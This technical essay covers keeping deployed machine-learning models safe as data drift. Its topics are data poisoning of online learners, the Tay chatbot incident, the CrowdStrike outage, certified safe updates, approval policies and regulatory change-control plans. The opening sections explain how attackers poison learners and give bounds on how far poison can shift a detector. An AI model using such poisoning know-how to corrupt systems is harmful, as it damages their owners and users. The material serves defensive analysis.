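*Data poisoning* means supplying training data that will make a model err in ways the attacker wants. An attacker can poison a model before its maker locks it but not afterwards, while a model that learns in use stays exposed. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) points out that the attacker may be able to watch how earlier poison affected the model and adjust the next attempt, which could make the threat more severe than poisoning a fixed dataset.

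*Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) finds that, in a theoretical model of online learning with very large batches, accuracy drops abruptly once the attack passes a certain strength. If real systems behave this way, a small loss today does not mean that a slightly stronger attack would also do little harm.

The best-known public example is Tay, a chatbot often cited as a model that users corrupted through its training. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day after it posted racist messages. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning".

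According to Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016), a dedicated group exploited a weakness that made Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeat offensive statements. A chatbot with locked parameters can still repeat what a user has just written, so locking alone would not have prevented those messages. Microsoft had stress-tested Tay but admitted it was not prepared for what a wider audience would do.

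### How far can an attacker move a learner?

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) answered this question for one of the simplest learners in intrusion detection. The detector averages n examples of normal network traffic and raises an alarm when a new example is further than a distance r from that average. It updates the average with the examples it accepts, so an attacker can try to shift the average until an attack looks normal.

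An accepted example lies within r of the average. If n stays fixed, one example can therefore move the average by at most r/n, and moving it by D times r takes at least

D × n examples

If the detector keeps all its past data, n grows and each new example counts for less. The minimum is then

n × (e^D − 1) examples

| Distance moved, in multiples of r | Fixed window of 1,000 | All data kept, starting from 1,000 |
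|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 147,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | about 22 million |

Keeping all data makes it extremely hard for an attacker to shift the model far. An owner who expects attacks therefore has a reason to choose a longer data window than drift alone would justify, and to accept that the model will respond more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

A limit on the attacker's share of the data gives stronger protection. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the examples, honest traffic keeps pulling the average back, and the two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D. The average shift therefore cannot exceed

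D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the average by at most about 0.05 times r, and one with 20% by at most 0.25 times r, no matter how long the attack lasts. This version of the bound assumes that honest traffic does not drift and that the detector accepts all of it. Kloft and Laskov also analyse the case without the second assumption, where the attack may cause only a limited number of false alarms.

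*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to other online learners when a small fraction of users supply poisoned feedback. The owner still has to know roughly how large that fraction is, which may be impossible if anybody can open a thousand accounts.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reach a more pessimistic result for models that learn from successive batches and penalise large parameter changes. If an attacker can poison a fixed share of batches and shift their average, no choice of penalty guarantees that the model will settle on the right answer. The poison is statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the world, so a penalty strong enough to block it would also block learning.

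The defender's prospects are better if the attacker can poison only a limited number of batches, however long learning continues. Hu and Duan's defence compares two consecutive updates, because a large update by itself might come from poisoned data or from clean data correcting earlier poison. It rejects suspicious updates, which amounts to locking the model for that batch.

### Defences and the time they take

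Vetting labels stops an attacker from getting a malicious file labelled as harmless in the training data. But *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that to label new malware, experts must either take it apart by hand or run it in an isolated environment, and neither method scales well.

Delaying the use of new data gives the labels time to become reliable. If a maker had labelled Joyce and colleagues' 6,315 evasive files from their first scans, the next model would have been trained to treat all of them as harmless. Joyce and colleagues called a file benign only if no antivirus product detected it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Even 30 days may be too short, since Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Late labels also delay drift alarms based on error rates, which is why *Detecting Concept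 Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes such detectors as of limited use for malware.

The owner can also limit how far each update moves the model. With a single parameter θ, and new data that favour the value m, a simple version of the penalty that Hu and Duan study chooses θ to minimise

½ × (θ − m)² + ½ × H × (θ − θ_old)²

The solution moves θ a fraction 1/(1 + H) of the way to m. With H = 9, one poisoned batch can move the model only a tenth of the way to the attacker's target. After a real change of the same size, the model then needs seven updates to get halfway to its new target and 22 to get 90% of the way. Such limits do not always work. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) gives conditions under which four standard defences resist rapid poisoning and conditions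 under which they allow it. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was.

Signing an update takes little time and stops outsiders from replacing it, but it does not protect customers from the maker's own mistakes. Makers can limit the harm from those mistakes with a *staged rollout*, which sends the update to a few machines first and to larger groups later if nothing goes wrong. If a problem appears, they can return to the previous version, which is called *rollback*.

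Suppose a maker has a million customer machines to update. It sends the update to 1% of them, then to 10%, then to all, with a six-hour wait after each of the first two stages. A fault that shows up within six hours affects 10,000 machines instead of a million. But 90% of the machines wait 12 hours for protection against a new attack, and the attacker can use that delay to attack them.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

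CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs a sensor on each customer's machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a small content update to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Windows machines that received it crashed, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the update affected 8.5 million devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare providers.

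A faulty update, not an attacker or a machine-learning model, caused the 2024 CrowdStrike crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two update channels. The slower one delivers full sensor releases, which include the models that run on customers' machines. CrowdStrike tests each release, installs it on its own machines, passes it to early adopters and only then offers it to everyone. Customers can stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was "Rapid Response Content", a set of rules for matching suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike sent directly from the cloud to keep up with new threats. It had passed an automatic check but had no staged rollout, and customers could not control this content by delaying sensor releases.

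CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the rules and the program that read them. The rule definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing input. The automatic check missed the problem because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

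The sensor code had contained this fault since February. Four earlier sets of rules had worked without trouble, but none had used the faulty code, so their success was weak evidence that the July update would be safe. A locked model can fail in the same way if its owner treats the files around it as harmless settings and updates them without a full test.

Rollback worked only for machines that had not yet received the file. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crash. A machine that cannot start normally may not be able to download a fix, so a rollback plan needs a way to restore the old version that does not depend on the new one running.

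CrowdStrike has since added staged deployment for this content, with a waiting period between stages, and has given customers more control over when they receive it. It expects the stages to reveal crashes, surges in false alarms and slow performance. The correct labels may arrive weeks after the last stage, so the stages are less likely to reveal that a new model misses more malware, and the maker has to check for that before release.

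Makers can delay a new model longer than they can delay rules against a specific new attack. Joyce and colleagues' detector worked well on ordinary new files for 12 weeks, so a maker could spend some of that time testing a new model and releasing it in stages. The rules are more urgent, but even a short first stage on a few machines would probably have exposed the fault in the July file, which crashed machines the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of routine notification.

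## Can an update be shown to be safe before it is made?

A staged rollout limits how many customers receive a bad update, but some must receive it before anyone notices the fault. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that can be established before release, or that cover a whole series of updates. Each guarantee compares the updated model with a reference, such as a fixed error limit, an earlier version or a target rate, and averages over some set of cases. How useful the guarantee is under drift depends on the reference and on which cases it averages over.

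### A certified region for the parameters

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from a procedure M that takes the current parameters θ and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the parameters. They call the procedure δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

E_{P₀}[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), X, Y)] ≤ δ

Here φ is a penalty (for example, 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one), P₀ is the distribution of the old data, and δ is the highest error rate the owner will tolerate on the old data. "Every possible D′" includes data chosen by an attacker, so a poisoned batch cannot push the error rate on the old data above δ, though it can still spoil what the model learns from the new data.

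The method certifies a region of parameter values, because nobody can test every dataset. If every point in the region meets the requirement, any update that ends inside the region is safe, whatever data or training method produced it. In the simplest version, the region is a box with one interval for each parameter.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w. It multiplies a blood measurement by w and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1.5. At present w is 1, and the certified interval turns out to be [0.8, 1.3]. The owner gets there as follows:

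1. The owner sets a requirement, such as at most 10% errors, and collects labelled cases from the old data.
2. For each case, the software works out every output that a w in the interval could produce. An ill patient with a measurement of 2 gets between 1.6 and 2.6, which always triggers the alarm. A healthy patient with a measurement of 1 gets between 0.8 and 1.3, which never does. A healthy patient with a measurement of 1.4 gets between 1.12 and 1.82, so the software counts an error, even though the current model is right.
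3. The software widens the interval while the worst-case error rate stays within the limit and narrows it when the rate goes over. It then checks the final interval separately, because the search can overstep the limit slightly.
4. The owner trains the model on new data by any method. If training proposes a w of 1.1, the value stands. If it proposes 1.6, the software replaces it with 1.3, the nearest certified value. At 1.6, the healthy patient with a measurement of 1 would have set off a false alarm.

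In a real network, the range of outputs from one layer becomes the range of inputs to the next. This calculation takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. It is conservative because the ranges include combinations of values that cannot occur together, but the overestimate grows with the depth and width of the network. In a deep network, the parameters of the early layers may be confined to such narrow intervals that they are effectively frozen.

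If the model later learns a second task, the owner certifies a region for that task too and keeps further updates within the overlap, so each added requirement leaves less room for later learning. If the second interval were [1.1, 1.6], the next update would have to stay within [1.1, 1.3].

The labelled cases are only a sample, so the measured error rate has to be below δ by some margin. For a penalty between 0 and 1 and N independent cases, the owner can be confident with probability 1 − β if

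measured worst-case error rate ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying a limit of 10% requires a measured rate of at most 6.1%. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 1.2 points. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of the penalty. For 1,000 cases and the largest possible variance, its margin is 7.1 points. Both formulas assume that the cases were not used to choose the region, so an owner should search for the region with one set of cases and certify it with another.

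### What the experiments covered

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, which a small network learned two at a time. The network had two convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in an image) of eight channels each, and one further layer. The method's average accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods for preventing catastrophic forgetting, most of which offer no guarantee. An earlier method with guarantees, InterContiNet, tended to produce intervals too narrow to allow learning. Training on two tasks took 16 seconds without any protection and 43 seconds with the new method, including 13 seconds to compute the region.

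For larger models, the researchers certified only the last part. In a test on photographs, they trained an 18-layer image network on the first task and then updated only the classifier at its end. In a test on hate speech, large language models converted each comment into a list of numbers, and the researchers certified and updated only a single linear layer that classified those lists. The updated classifiers kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original comments but sometimes lost a little accuracy on the new ones. These experiments do not show that a whole language model can get a useful certificate.

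Even a large region can leave out the parameter changes that a new task needs. In one digit test, a model confined to an ordinary region reached 20% accuracy on the second task. The researchers then used a little data from that task to identify the parameters most important to it, and froze the rest, 82.5% of the total, before computing the region. Accuracy rose to 73% on average, although it varied widely between runs. Freezing some parameters without that data raised accuracy to 39% at best. A maker can collect such data in advance when it plans to add a new type of scanner, but not when drift is unexpected.

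*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards. After each training step, it moves the parameters back into a set certified as safe for the first task. The proof covers safety in the first task, but the certified set may contain no policy that performs well in either the first task or the new one.

### When the old labels are wrong

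The certificate limits R₀, the risk on the old data with the old labels. Under concept drift, this can become a guarantee of failure. Suppose the mix of inputs stays the same but the correct answer changes for a share q of cases. An updated model that still gives the old answer in all but a share δ of cases must have a new error rate of at least

q − δ

If a tax reform changes the correct classification of 30% of returns, a model certified to misclassify at most 5% of returns under the old rules will misclassify at least 25% under the new ones. The owner would have to remove the certificate before the model could learn the new rules.

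The method works better for covariate shift. The car detector from the first section could learn to recognise cars in snow while keeping a guaranteed accuracy on sunny pictures, because the old labels are still right. The method also works well for recurring drift, provided the inputs show which concept currently applies.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that leaving a model unchanged also satisfies their definition of a safe update, as long as the original model meets the requirement. A locked model therefore has the same guarantee without the mathematics, and the owner of an updated model needs separate evidence that the update helped.

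The guarantee also limits only the average error across all patients. If the original model errs on 5% of patients and the limit is 10%, an update could make every correct prediction wrong for a group comprising 5% of patients without exceeding the limit. The owner could certify a region for each group and keep updates within the overlap of those regions, but this would need enough labelled cases from every group and would leave less room for learning.

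### Updates that only look better

Makers usually test many candidate updates and keep the one that scores best, so its measured gain tends to overstate its real gain. Suppose 20 candidates are exactly as good as the current model, and chance shifts each measured gain independently with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The one with the highest measured gain will appear to be about 1.9 points better than the current model on average.

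Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often people are misled when they accept any update with a positive gain on validation data. In five collections of datasets and simulated tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates left performance on separate data unchanged or worse. These false improvements made up 38% to 64% of accepted updates when the measured gain was half a point or less, compared with at most 4% when it exceeded two points.

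BRIDGE is a stricter acceptance rule. It splits the labelled data into three parts, uses two to choose a candidate update and the third to measure its gain, then rotates the parts and combines the results. To allow for chance, it recomputes the gain on 20,000 random resamples of those results. It accepts the update only if the 5th percentile of these gains exceeds a minimum set in advance. In every collection, at most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements. In 12 clinical tasks, that share fell from 20% to zero.

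The average gain per accepted update was 1.8 to 3.1 times as high as under the simple rule. This average leaves out the real improvements that the stricter rule rejected, so it does not show which rule produces the larger total gain. BRIDGE also chooses the candidate again, on all three parts, before deployment, so the test supports the method of choosing an update more directly than it supports the exact version deployed. The test also does not protect against later drift, because it can use only the labels available on the day of the decision.

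A maker that releases frequent updates may not be able to gather a new test set for each one. Reusing the old set is risky because the maker learns from every result and can gradually fit the model to that set. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe two existing protections: rounding the reported results, so that the maker learns less from each one, and dividing the permitted error among all the modifications. For 20 modifications and a total error of 5%, each test would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. This is stricter than necessary when the modifications are similar, because similar models tend to pass or fail together. The team, which included FDA researchers, developed corrections that account for this similarity.

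### Small permitted losses that add up

Regulators often ask whether a new product is "non-inferior" to the old one, which means that any loss in performance is smaller than a stated margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and each version only has to match the one before it within that margin. A model that starts with 90% accuracy can fall to almost 70% in ten updates, even if every test is correct. Researchers who study drug trials call this gradual loss *bio-creep*. The danger is greater for software because makers can propose updates quickly.

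Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated policies that approve updates automatically. An update could lose up to 5 points of sensitivity or specificity if it improved the other. The researchers compared six policies:

- locking the first version
- approving everything
- testing each update against the original version
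- testing each update against the latest approved version
- testing each update against all approved versions, with a limit on the expected number of bad approvals
- testing each update against all approved versions, with a limit that loosens after proven improvements.

They ran the policies on several simulated histories. In the first column of the table, each version the maker proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternated between decline and improvement every ten periods. In the third, the maker retrained on a growing dataset. The table shows sensitivity, and the figures for specificity were similar in the first two histories.

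| Policy | Gradual deterioration, final version | Decline and improvement, final version | Growing dataset, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | uninformative | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Test against the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Test against the latest | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Test against all, fixed limit | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
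| Test against all, limit with rewards | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Testing only against the latest version led to about nine approved updates in the first history, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Testing against the original version prevented most of that loss, but in the second history it allowed later versions to lose much of what earlier ones had gained. Only the policies that tested against all approved versions did well in both histories.

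The fixed limit works like a budget. Each new proposal uses up part of a permitted error α, and the policy must keep

Σ α_t ≤ α

where the sum covers recent tests. With α at 0.2, for example, the policy can afford 20 tests at the 1% level at any one time. A test's share returns to the budget once it is old enough to leave the window, so the limit applies to each window and not to the product's whole life. With rewards, the maker also earns extra budget whenever a new version proves clearly superior to the previous benchmark.

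This caution lowers performance when updates are good. In the third history, the fixed limit gave an average sensitivity of 0.825, almost 10 percentage points below approving every update, although both ended at about 0.95. Most of that loss affected patients in the early periods. Those patients still did far better than they would have with the first version, whose sensitivity stayed at 0.574.

### Approving updates while the data drift

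Feng and colleagues designed their policies for a stable population. In a simulation where drift affected all versions alike, so that the better version stayed better, bad approvals remained rare. When drift kept changing which version was better, the fixed-limit policy approved versions that looked good only for a time, and final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the locked model. The researchers suggest having human experts do a full review every couple of years and approving updates automatically in between.

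A year later, Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, allowed the data to drift but assumed a limit on how much the risk of any version can rise from recent periods to the next. The system can also abstain from a prediction, for example by leaving the case to a doctor, at a fixed cost c. It runs several approval strategies at once, from always abstaining to approving everything, and gives more influence to those that did well on recent labelled cases:

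new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × latest average loss)

In the simulations, λ was about 1.6. At that value, if one strategy's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other falls by about 15% each period, and by about 80% over ten periods.

Feng proves that the average loss stays below c + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. Always abstaining, which leaves every case to a doctor, gives an average loss of exactly c, so the search for better strategies is guaranteed to raise the average loss by less than ε. In the simulations, ε was a generous 60% of c.

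The observed results were better than the guarantee. On records of intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019, the loss of a locked model rose from 0.08 to 0.10, which was the loss assigned to abstaining. Feng's method kept the average loss near 0.08. Approving every quarterly retrain without a test gave the lowest loss, 0.075, but nobody could have known that in advance. Feng's method needs a representative sample of correctly labelled cases in every period, so it cannot protect patients whose outcomes take years to appear.

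*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) presents a guarantee for AI systems that analyse data and decide whether an effect is real. The developer freezes each proposed version before simulating the data that will test it, so the version cannot have been fitted to that test. The procedure limits the probability of approving any invalid version over the system's whole life. It could help evaluate updates under a predetermined change control plan. But the developer needs simulations in which the right answer is known, and for a diagnostic model under concept drift, those simulations would have to reproduce the relation that is changing.

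### Recalibration with a guarantee

A safer update leaves the model locked and adapts only a small correction to its output. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) does this with the two-number correction described earlier. The method starts with a probability distribution over the two numbers, a and b, centred on the values that fit the initial data. It revises this distribution after every labelled patient. If the starting distribution is narrow, the correction stays close to the original. A second version assumes that the best values of a and b may change over time, so it adapts more readily.

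The researchers measure safety by what they call Type I regret:

Type I regret = max(0, average loss of the updated model − average loss of the locked model)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Type II regret compares the updated model with the best series of corrections chosen in hindsight, so it measures the extra loss from adapting too slowly. Locking the model keeps Type I regret at zero but can make Type II regret very large.

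For the simpler method, Type I regret after T patients is at most of the order of

(d/T) × ln(1 + T/d)

where d is the number of values in the correction. Leaving out constant factors, this is 0.079 for two values after 100 patients and 0.012 after 1,000. For 50 values, it is still 0.15 after 1,000 patients. The guarantee is therefore useful for a small correction but says little about one with many inputs. The version that expects change has an extra term that does not shrink with time, which is the price of adapting faster.

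These bounds hold for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent. They also prevent bio-creep in the average loss, because the comparison is always with the original model rather than the latest correction.

The team tested the methods on 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020, using a model that predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration index of zero.

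| Method | Average AUC | Average calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Recalibrated, simpler method | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Recalibrated, expecting change | 0.907 | 0.450 |
| Refitted regularly, no guarantee | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Locked and refitted models combined, expecting change | 0.925 | 0.482 |

The correction in the last row combines the outputs of the locked model and a regularly refitted one, learning how much weight to give each. It matched the refitted model's ranking, improved its calibration and kept the guarantee. The result is from one hospital system and one disease, but it suggests that a correction can keep the guarantee without losing much accuracy.

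Feng and colleagues warn that the updated model can be worse than the locked one for a while, especially early on or after a bad refit. In one simulation, they suddenly cut the data for refitting from 75 cases to 30, and every method they tried got worse before recovering. The guarantee also doesn't cover subgroups unless the owner runs a separate correction for each. In another simulation, a correction that took account of group membership improved the minority's average calibration index from 0.590 to 0.498, while the majority's worsened from 0.176 to 0.233. The method also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, which may not be true if doctors act on the predictions.

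### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal methods attach a range to each prediction instead of keeping the prediction itself accurate. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for five days, and 90% of its past predictions were within two days of the truth. The hospital can then report a range of three to seven days. If past and future patients were equally likely to arrive in any order, about 90% of such ranges will contain the actual length of stay. Drift breaks this condition, so many more stays may fall outside their ranges after, for example, a change in discharge policy.

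Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the ranges after each outcome with one line of arithmetic:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target share of ranges that miss the truth, such as 0.1, and err_t is 1 if the latest range missed and 0 if it did not. The software makes the next range wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α_t of past cases, where α_t is the working value of α. The step size γ controls how fast the width changes. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009 and widens the next range, while a hit raises it by 0.001 and narrows the range. Nine hits therefore cancel out one miss, which matches the target of one miss in ten.

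The proof is short. If α_t falls below 0, the range includes every possible value and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the steps gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ × Σ(α − err_t)

and because α_{T+1} cannot leave its limits,

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

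With γ = 0.01, a starting value of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.91/100, or about 0.9 percentage points. The long-run miss rate is therefore between 9.1% and 10.9%, no matter how the data drift or how bad the model is. The same proof gives a tighter upper limit of about 10.1% in this example, because the miss rate can exceed the target only if α_t ends below its starting value, and α_t can fall by at most 0.11.

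Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. For the election, they ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone to imitate results arriving from east to west. Ranges with a fixed α fell well below 90% coverage when the count moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% throughout. On share prices, the adaptive method also did well over shorter periods, but its coverage swung much more widely when they measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility. The long-run guarantee was the same for both error measures, so short-run performance depends on choices that the guarantee does not cover.

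*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over a stream of cases. A method could satisfy it by giving nine of every ten patients a range that includes every possible length of stay and the tenth an empty range. The miss rate would be exactly 10%, but every range would be useless. The guarantee would also hold if the ranges were wrong for every patient in a group making up 10% of the total and right for everyone else. A doctor who sees a range of three to seven days therefore cannot conclude that this patient has a 90% chance of leaving within it.

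The update also needs each outcome before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem. A hospital with 40 new patients a day and a 30-day wait for outcomes would make about 1,200 predictions before the first result affected a range.

A hospital worried about a particular group could run a separate α_t for it, but a small group gets a much weaker guarantee. For 200 patients and a γ of 0.01, the bound is 46 percentage points. Raising γ to 0.1 reduces the bound to 5 points, but two misses at the start would then lower α_t from 0.1 to −0.08. Each of the next eight patients would get a range that includes every possible length of stay.

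## What do regulators allow to change after approval?

A maker that can show an update is safe may still need a regulator's permission to release it. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) explains that in the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to file a supplement or a new submission before making certain changes to a product on the market. Retraining can count as such a change even if only the training data are new. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the regulator authorises a list of future changes in advance, together with the tests they must pass. The maker then needs no further submission to release a version that passes.

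In the earlier example of a four-month review, each version's training data were ten months old by the time the next version was released. A plan removes the four-month wait for review from every release it covers.

### How the FDA came to authorise plans

The FDA (2024) traces the idea to its 2019 discussion paper on AI software, in which it proposed that makers submit one document describing the changes they expected as the model learned and another describing how they would make and test those changes. According to the law firm Covington's client alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them. One covered software from Caption Health that guides users through an ultrasound scan of the heart. Al-Faruque dates the FDA's explicit authority to a 2022 law. The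 agency issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

Many AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, it may have changed since the FDA cleared it. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* reports that, under the FDA's guidance, the maker compares the new product with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan. A later version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared that version.

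This rule limits one form of the bio-creep described earlier. If a maker's plan lets a device's sensitivity fall from 90% to 88%, a competitor cannot use the weaker version as its standard. An improvement made under a plan also does not immediately raise the standard for competitors.

The maker runs the tests that the plan requires, so the FDA depends on the maker's quality system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and recording changes. According to Mondaq, faults in that system can block approval of the highest-risk devices, and can delay a 510(k) clearance if they pose a serious risk.

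Plans make it harder to find out how often makers retrain medical models. Makers had reported retraining only six of 416 AI devices by July 2023, but a maker that retrains under a plan does not file a new submission, so the update may never appear in the records used for such counts. Counting the devices with plans would not show how often makers retrain them, because a plan permits changes without requiring them.

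### The three parts of a plan

Regulators from several countries, working together in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), have since agreed on what a plan should contain. IMDRF published its final document, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90), on 6 August 2026. The document is not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans.

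A plan can include only changes that would otherwise need authorisation and that stay within the device's original intended use. For example, a maker might use newer data to extend a model to more of the patient population it already serves. The maker could not use a plan to turn a program that sorts scans by urgency into one that makes diagnoses.

N90 divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of changes* lists each planned change, the reason for it and its limits. It states whether every customer will get the same change or whether hospitals or patients will get different ones. It also states whether software will make the change automatically or a person has to act.
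- The *change plan* sets out the data, tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and explains how the maker will deploy the new version and inform users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together, and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

IMDRF says acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. A new version must also keep meeting requirements that the change was not meant to affect. For example, a maker that retrains a model to detect more infections has to check that false alarms have not become more common.

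N90 allows for adaptive models, since a plan may include automatic changes and changes specific to one site or patient. IMDRF warns that some countries may not allow such local changes and that regulators may find them hard to review. The US approach has been narrower. The American College of Radiology (ACR) commented that the FDA's draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime applied only to improvements that the maker had locked, including those released under a plan, and asked the FDA to add provisions for models that update in real time. In practice, a US plan therefore mostly covers a series of locked models.

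### A retraining plan for the infection model

Suppose the maker of the hospital infection model from the earlier examples wants to retrain it every January. The model raises an alarm when the predicted risk reaches 0.30.

The maker writes in the description of changes that it will refit the same type of network to the past three years of records from adult wards. The inputs will stay the same, and every hospital will get the same version. The maker also plans a local change that lets each hospital choose its own alarm threshold between 0.25 and 0.40. The plan does not cover new inputs, children, or using the score to choose an antibiotic.

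In the change plan, the maker promises to collect a new test set every year. It will contain 500 patients with a confirmed infection and 2,000 without one, all from the latest three months and none from the training data. The maker will run the old and new versions on the same patients, at a threshold of 0.30. The new version must detect at least 80% of infections and correctly clear at least 88% of uninfected patients, both with 95% confidence. It must also detect at least 80% of infections among test patients with kidney disease, in whom infection is harder to recognise.

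"With 95% confidence" means that the maker compares the requirement with a lower bound instead of the measured share itself. If p is the measured share and n the number of patients, a common approximation is

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 500 infected patients, a measured sensitivity of 83% gives a lower bound of 80.2% and just passes, while 82% gives a lower bound of 79.2% and fails.

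The impact assessment has to cover how the two changes affect each other. Retraining may lower the scores of typical infected patients, so a threshold of 0.40 that worked well with the old version could miss many more infections with the new one. The maker therefore requires each hospital with its own threshold to retest that threshold before switching versions. IMDRF advises makers to consider such interactions between global and local changes.

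The assessment should also cover feedback from treatment, because early antibiotics prompted by an alarm can make high-risk patients look safe in the next training set. To guard against bio-creep, the maker could run the originally authorised version on each year's test set as well.

Before releasing an update, the maker tells hospitals what has changed and revises the device's labelling. IMDRF advises makers to describe only changes they have already made, so that doctors do not mistake a planned improvement for one in the version they are using.

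### What happens when a test fails

In the first January, the maker gets these results:

| Measure | Version in use | Retrained version | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections detected, all patients | 390 of 500 (78%) | 440 of 500 (88%) | 80%, with 95% confidence |
| Infections detected, kidney disease | 51 of 60 (85%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 80% |
| Uninfected patients correctly cleared | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 1,820 of 2,000 (91%) | 88%, with 95% confidence |

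The retrained version easily passes both overall tests, with lower bounds of 85.6% for infections and 89.9% for uninfected patients. But it fails the test for patients with kidney disease, so the maker is not allowed to release it. N90 requires the change plan to explain how the maker will record such a failure and keep the failed version out of service.

The version in use therefore stays, although drift has pushed its overall sensitivity below the 80% required of its replacement. The retrained version would have caught 50 more of the 500 infections overall, with six fewer in patients with kidney disease and 56 more in other patients. A failed test keeps a doubtful version out of the hospital but doesn't show that the old one is still good enough, so a good plan for a drifting model would also state when the maker must warn hospitals or withdraw the version in use.

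If the plan allows it, the maker could retrain the model with more kidney patients in the training data and test it again. Each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the plan could limit the maker to one more attempt, tested on new patients.

A more promising fix might be to use the old version for patients with kidney disease and the new one for everyone else. The plan does not describe this, so the maker would have to revise the plan. IMDRF expects most revisions to need a new authorisation, though some countries may allow minor ones without one.

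The failure may also be due to chance, since the subgroup has only 60 infected patients. A version that detects 85% of infections in that group would fall below 80% in about one test in ten. A larger sample would make these false failures less common, but the maker would have to wait longer for enough confirmed cases.

### Can a maker plan for drift it has not seen?

A maker writes its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) before drift occurs, so the plan may not cover the drift that follows. For example, a maker might plan for an ageing population and then face a new virus. This is one argument for the continuous monitoring that Babic and colleagues preferred.

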